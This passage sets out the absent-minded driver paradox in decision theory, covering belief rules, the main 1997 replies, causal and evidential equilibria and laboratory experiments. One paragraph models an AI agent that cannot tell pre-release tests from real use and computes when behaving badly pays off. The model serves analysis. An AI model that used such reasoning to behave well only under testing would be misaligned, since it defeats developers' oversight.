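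As Grove and Halpern observed, this rule makes the value at the intersection 4/3 again, but only if the driver averages the payoffs of complete plays rather than the node values. Half of the 2/3 that he assigns to the first node comes from the play in which he exits there. If he learned that he was at the first intersection, he would therefore think himself as likely to exit as to continue, even though his own strategy has him exit only a third of the time. Averaging node values instead would give 2/3 · 4/3 + 1/3 · 2 = 14/9, which is neither 4/3 nor 8/5.

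The main argument against Z-consistency is that it exposes a player to a money pump, a series of bets that each look good but together lose money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a player visits an infoset once or twice, and she can't tell the visits apart. The Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers have debated since Adam Elga's 2000 paper, has the same structure. Experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, make her forget any earlier waking, and ask how likely it is that the coin called for one waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3, the probability under consistency, and "halvers" answer 1/2, the probability under Z-consistency.

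At every visit, someone offers the player a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin called for one visit and loses $1 otherwise. With Z-consistent beliefs, she expects to gain 5 cents per bet, so she accepts. She then wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents. With consistent beliefs, she expects to lose 30 cents per bet, so she refuses. Piccione and Rubinstein adopted consistency for their analysis, but wrote that they had no firm view about which definition was right.

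### The claimed paradox

The driver's best plan seems to stop being best once he begins to carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein's argument can be set out as five premises:

1. In the bar, the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3.
2. When he reaches an intersection, he learns nothing new, because he was certain to reach one, and his preferences haven't changed.
3. Someone whose information and preferences haven't changed has no reason to abandon an optimal plan.
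4. At an intersection, he should maximise his expected payoff given his belief about where he is.
5. He can choose one exit probability there that will apply both now and at any later intersection.

From the first three premises, it follows that he should keep his plan. From the last two, it follows that he should change it. If $\alpha$ is his probability of being at the first intersection, a new probability $p$ of continuing is worth

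$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)\,(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = (7\alpha - 3)/(6\alpha)$, or at 0 if that is negative. The original $p = 2/3$ is best only if $\alpha = 1$, in other words if he is sure that he hasn't passed an exit. With $\alpha = 3/5$ the best choice is $p = 1/3$. He would now exit with probability 2/3, and he would expect 9/5 instead of 8/5. Yet a driver who always exits with probability 2/3 earns only 1 per trip.

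His new choice also conflicts with the belief that led to it. If he exits with probability 2/3 at every intersection, he should believe that he is at the first one with probability 3/4, and then the best choice is to exit with probability 1/2. Repeating the calculation gives 7/12, then 13/24, and so on towards 5/9, the only exit probability that is best given the belief it produces. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if, at every infoset that play reaches, no other strategy for the rest of the game does better given consistent beliefs. The driver's only time-consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9, so his only optimal strategy is not time consistent. Exiting with probability 5/9 gives an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19.

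The conflict is starker if he can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. But if this reasoning leads him to exit, it would have led him to exit at the first intersection too. He must therefore be at the first one, where he should continue, so the reasoning is circular.

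Even when players can randomise, the optimal plan in such an example may be pure. Suppose a player can visit one information set twice before moving on to another, choosing left or right each time. Left three times pays 1, left followed by right twice pays 3, and everything else pays 0. The best plan is always to go left. But when she reaches the first information set, she thinks it equally likely that this is her first or second visit. Switching to right from then on would pay 3 if it is her second visit and 0 if it is her first, so the switch looks to be worth 3/2, more than the 1 she gets from her plan.

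### Holding the other intersection fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They reject the premise that, once on the road, he can choose for both intersections at once. At either intersection he can decide only what to do there, though he knows that the same reasoning will lead him to the same action at the other. Because he is absent-minded, he can coordinate his actions at the two intersections only before he sets out.

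The right test of a strategy is then whether he would want to depart from it at the current intersection, given that he follows it at the other one. Suppose he exits with probability 1/3 at the other. With consistent beliefs, the two actions are worth

$$\text{exit: } \tfrac35 \cdot 0 + \tfrac25 \cdot 4 = \tfrac85, \qquad \text{continue: } \tfrac35 \cdot 2 + \tfrac25 \cdot 1 = \tfrac85.$$

The driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. He would want to deviate from any other strategy. If he exits with probability $q$ at the other intersection, exiting now is worth $(4-4q)/(2-q)$ and continuing is worth $(2+2q)/(2-q)$, which are equal only if $q = 1/3$. He prefers to continue when $q$ is larger and to exit when it is smaller.

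Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same approach in their original paper, where they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that shaped it. The ordinary multi-self approach gives each infoset its own self, but here one infoset contains both of the driver's decisions. They therefore give each visit its own self, who takes the behaviour of his "twin-self" as fixed. They proved that, if beliefs are consistent, every optimal strategy passes this modified test in any one-player game. With the Z-consistent beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3 instead, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so the driver would abandon the best plan.

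### Gilboa's two agents

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Itzhak Gilboa argues that decision problems can and should be drawn so that no information set contains two nodes on the same path. On this view, the paradox arises because the game tree breaks basic, though often unstated, rules of decision theory.

He replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs. Chance decides, with equal probability, which of them acts at the first intersection, and the other acts at the second if the trip gets that far. Neither agent knows which intersection is his. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each agent exits with probability 1/3.

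In this version, the beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5 follow from ordinary Bayes' rule, because an agent acts at the first intersection with probability 1/2 and at the second with probability 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3. The gap between the two values is also simple to explain here. An agent gets to act with probability 5/6, and the game is then worth 8/5 to him. Otherwise the other agent has already taken the first exit and the payoff is 0, so the average is 5/6 · 8/5 = 4/3. Being called on to act is good news for an agent, while the original driver always knew that he would reach an intersection.

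The two-agent game also has equilibria in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the agent who continues comes first, they get home. Otherwise they take the disastrous exit, so the average payoff is 2. The original driver can't achieve this average because he can't assign different actions to his two visits.

### Piccione and Rubinstein's answers

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied to both. They find the assumptions of Aumann and colleagues plausible, but see no reason to treat them as the only way to read the game. Aumann and colleagues had written that it would take a "mysterious psychic process" for the driver to control his action at an intersection where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what process would convince him that a change of action now is a one-off, and not evidence of what he will do later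 in identical circumstances.

They object that Gilboa's game fits neither the physical situation nor any way a person would plausibly see it. By definition, the driver in this game cannot control his later action, so nothing paradoxical remains. The equilibrium with a payoff of 2 suggests that the game describes a different problem.

Aumann and colleagues had also challenged them to produce an explicit scenario that shows a paradox. Their reply describes a computer program that works out the rational strategy for the driver at each intersection. The driver can type Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some probability $p^*$ from then on. Intuitively, a rational driver should always type Y, whatever $p^*$ is. Suppose the program gives the planned strategy, and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. With consistent beliefs, typing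 N is worth

$$\tfrac85 + \tfrac65\,p^* - \tfrac95\,(p^*)^2,$$

which exceeds the 8/5 he gets from typing Y whenever $p^*$ lies strictly between 0 and 2/3. The only program he would never want to replace is the one that exits with probability 5/9, and they concede that this strategy would fail other tests. A driver who typed N for these reasons would do so at the first intersection too, and would then earn less than 4/3 on average. So the scenario brings out the conflict between the two ways of reasoning, but it doesn't give the driver a reason to regret his plan.

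Others who responded to the original paper reached 1/3 in different ways. Halpern supposed that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first intersection, where he faces the same future as he did in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that if he can infer from wanting to change the plan that he is at the first intersection, he should also be able to infer something from wanting to keep it. Battigalli allowed a player to change his current action and his plans for information sets that the original plan would never reach. Barton Lipman, by contrast, described reasoning that leads to 5/9, in which the driver assumes that the strategy he picks at an intersection will also apply at any later one.

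The practical advice was never much in dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a driver who can commit himself in the bar should commit to exiting with probability 1/3. But they deny that the game tree alone determines how he should reason if he can't commit. They also suggest that in cases like this we give up the rule of maximising expected payoff given one's beliefs. That rule is usually based on Leonard Savage's theory, in which the possible states of the world do not depend on what the person does. But here, whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first.

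### Matching beliefs to decision rules

The 1997 arguments mixed two questions: how to count repeated visits in a belief, and how much a single choice controls. Later work treats them together. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, so the driver takes his action at the other intersection as given. Evidential decision theory also considers what the action is evidence for, so the driver assumes that he has made or will make the same choice at the other intersection.

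Tewolde and colleagues pair causal decision theory with generalised thirding, and evidential decision theory with generalised double halving. Generalised thirding is the same as consistency. Generalised double halving, like Z-consistency, keeps the ordinary probabilities of complete plays. The paper calls a strategy an equilibrium under a pairing if the player does not want to depart from it at any infoset. An optimal plan is an equilibrium under both pairings, and in games without absentmindedness the two pairings have the same equilibria.

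For the driver, the causal pairing gives Aumann and colleagues' calculation. Under the evidential pairing, each play keeps its ordinary probability, so a strategy is worth $4p - 3p^2$ at the intersection, as in the bar. Both pairings give an exit probability of 1/3.

The mismatched pairs go wrong because they give the second visit too much or too little weight. A driver who uses consistent beliefs and chooses for both intersections counts it twice, once in the belief and once in the choice, and exits with probability 5/9. A driver who uses Z-consistent beliefs but changes only the current action gives it too little weight and exits with probability about 0.26. The money pump has the same explanation. If the player with Z-consistent beliefs assumes that accepting a bet now means accepting it at every visit, she expects to win $1.10 half the time and lose $2 half the time, so she refuses.

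The pairings can still disagree, since causal equilibria need not be optimal. If the first exit paid 1, the second 0 and the motel 2, always continuing would be best. But a driver who always exits is certain that he is at the first intersection. If he continued once, he would exit at the second and get 0, so always exiting is a causal equilibrium. Exiting with probability 3/4 is also a causal equilibrium, although its expected payoff of 7/8 is the lowest of any strategy. The only evidential equilibrium is to always continue.

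### Finding equilibria by computer

The causal pairing can be stated in terms of derivatives. Let $e$ and $c$ be the driver's probabilities of exiting and continuing, so that his plan is worth $4ce + c^2$. This value rises with $e$ at rate $4c$ and with $c$ at rate $4e + 2c$. At the best plan both rates are 8/3. Dividing 8/3 by the expected number of visits, 5/3, gives 8/5, the value of each action at the intersection. In general, a causal equilibrium is a point where no small shift in the probabilities raises the expected payoff to first order, known as a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point. The best plan is always such a point, but other plans may be too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* extends the idea to several players and proves that every game with imperfect recall has a causal equilibrium.

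Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a causal equilibrium to very high precision is complete for CLS, a class of problems that an algorithm can always solve by making step-by-step improvements in a continuous space, although it may need a huge number of steps. Gradient descent finds approximate causal equilibria in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks. Finding an evidential equilibrium is NP-hard, because with a single infoset it is the same as finding an optimal plan, which is hard even when the tree has only three levels.

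AI developers face a problem like the driver's when they test an agent that can't tell a test from real use. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark of 2026, an agent can behave well or badly. Before releasing it, the developer may test it up to twice, deciding each time with probability 4/5 to run another test. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0 for the agent. In real use, it earns 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability $g$ every time, its expected payoff is

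$$\tfrac{1}{25}\,(5 + 4g + 16g^2)\,(10 - 9g).$$

The best choice, $g = (31 + \sqrt{826})/108 \approx 0.55$, has value 2.43. Always behaving badly has value 2 and is also a causal equilibrium. Behaving well just once would rarely help, because the agent would expect to fail the next test.

Algorithms that improve a strategy step by step can therefore stop at different answers depending on where they start. One of them, regret matching+, is a sound method for finding causal equilibria, as work published after the benchmark proved.

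### Laboratory tests

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods can't make people absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent game instead. Both participants in a pair received the same payoff, and each decided without knowing which intersection they were at or whether their partner had already moved. When the experimenters repeatedly reshuffled the pairs, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both exit with probability 1/3. Pairs that stayed together learned to coordinate on one partner exiting and the other continuing, as in the equilibrium with an expected payoff of 2.

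Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, object that a second person changes the problem, because people may care about a partner's payoff or want to give the partner a chance to decide. They tried to make individuals forget by overloading them. In a student union, 54 undergraduates with handheld computers had five seconds per round to decide whether to exit or stay on a highway map and to match a letter for 10 cents. They saw each of 15 maps twice over 30 rounds, and their first answer for a map applied to its first exit and their second answer to its second exit.

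In a memory test afterwards, the students correctly said whether they had seen a map in an average of 7.53 out of 14 cases, excluding maps from the first and last rounds. Guessing would give an average of 7. The table shows where they ended up on four of the maps.

| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Took the first exit | Took the second exit | Drove to the end | Best exit probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
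| 1, 5, 2 | 65% | 14% | 22% | 1/3 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 77% | 12% | 12% | 1/4 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 36% | 20% | 43% | 0 |
| 2, 5, 4 | 64% | 18% | 18% | 0 |

The first map is the driver's problem with 1 added to every payoff. Students exited about twice as often as the best plan requires, and more often than the time-consistent rate of 5/9. At the end, they planned a single action for both exits on some maps. On the first map, 54 per cent planned to stay on the road though they had earlier taken the first exit, as did 57 per cent on the second map. Deck and Sarangi take this as evidence that people fall into the paradox. But the students also exited far too often on the last map, where neither the plan nor the driver's reasoning at an intersection favours exiting. The comparison with the students' plans is also imperfect, because they couldn't plan to randomise.

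In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (2014), Levati, Uhl and Zultan removed this difference. Their 144 participants divided 100 balls in an imaginary urn between "exit" and "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. They chose the division once per map when planning, and later twice per map without knowing which intersection they were at. There was no time pressure. For all ten sets of payoffs like the driver's, they chose to continue less often on the road than they had planned, by 31 per cent on average.

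Some participants may have remembered a map, or guessed that maps late in the session were repeats. In another version, the computer therefore randomly assigned their two choices to the intersections, so that memory couldn't help. The probability of continuing was still 15 per cent lower than planned. Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning predicts a gap in this direction, whereas a driver who reasons as Aumann and colleagues recommend would keep to his plan. But when the experimenters asked participants to guess where they were, those who guessed the second intersection exited more often, although guesses in this version were no better than chance. Part of the gap may therefore come from people acting as if they knew where they were.
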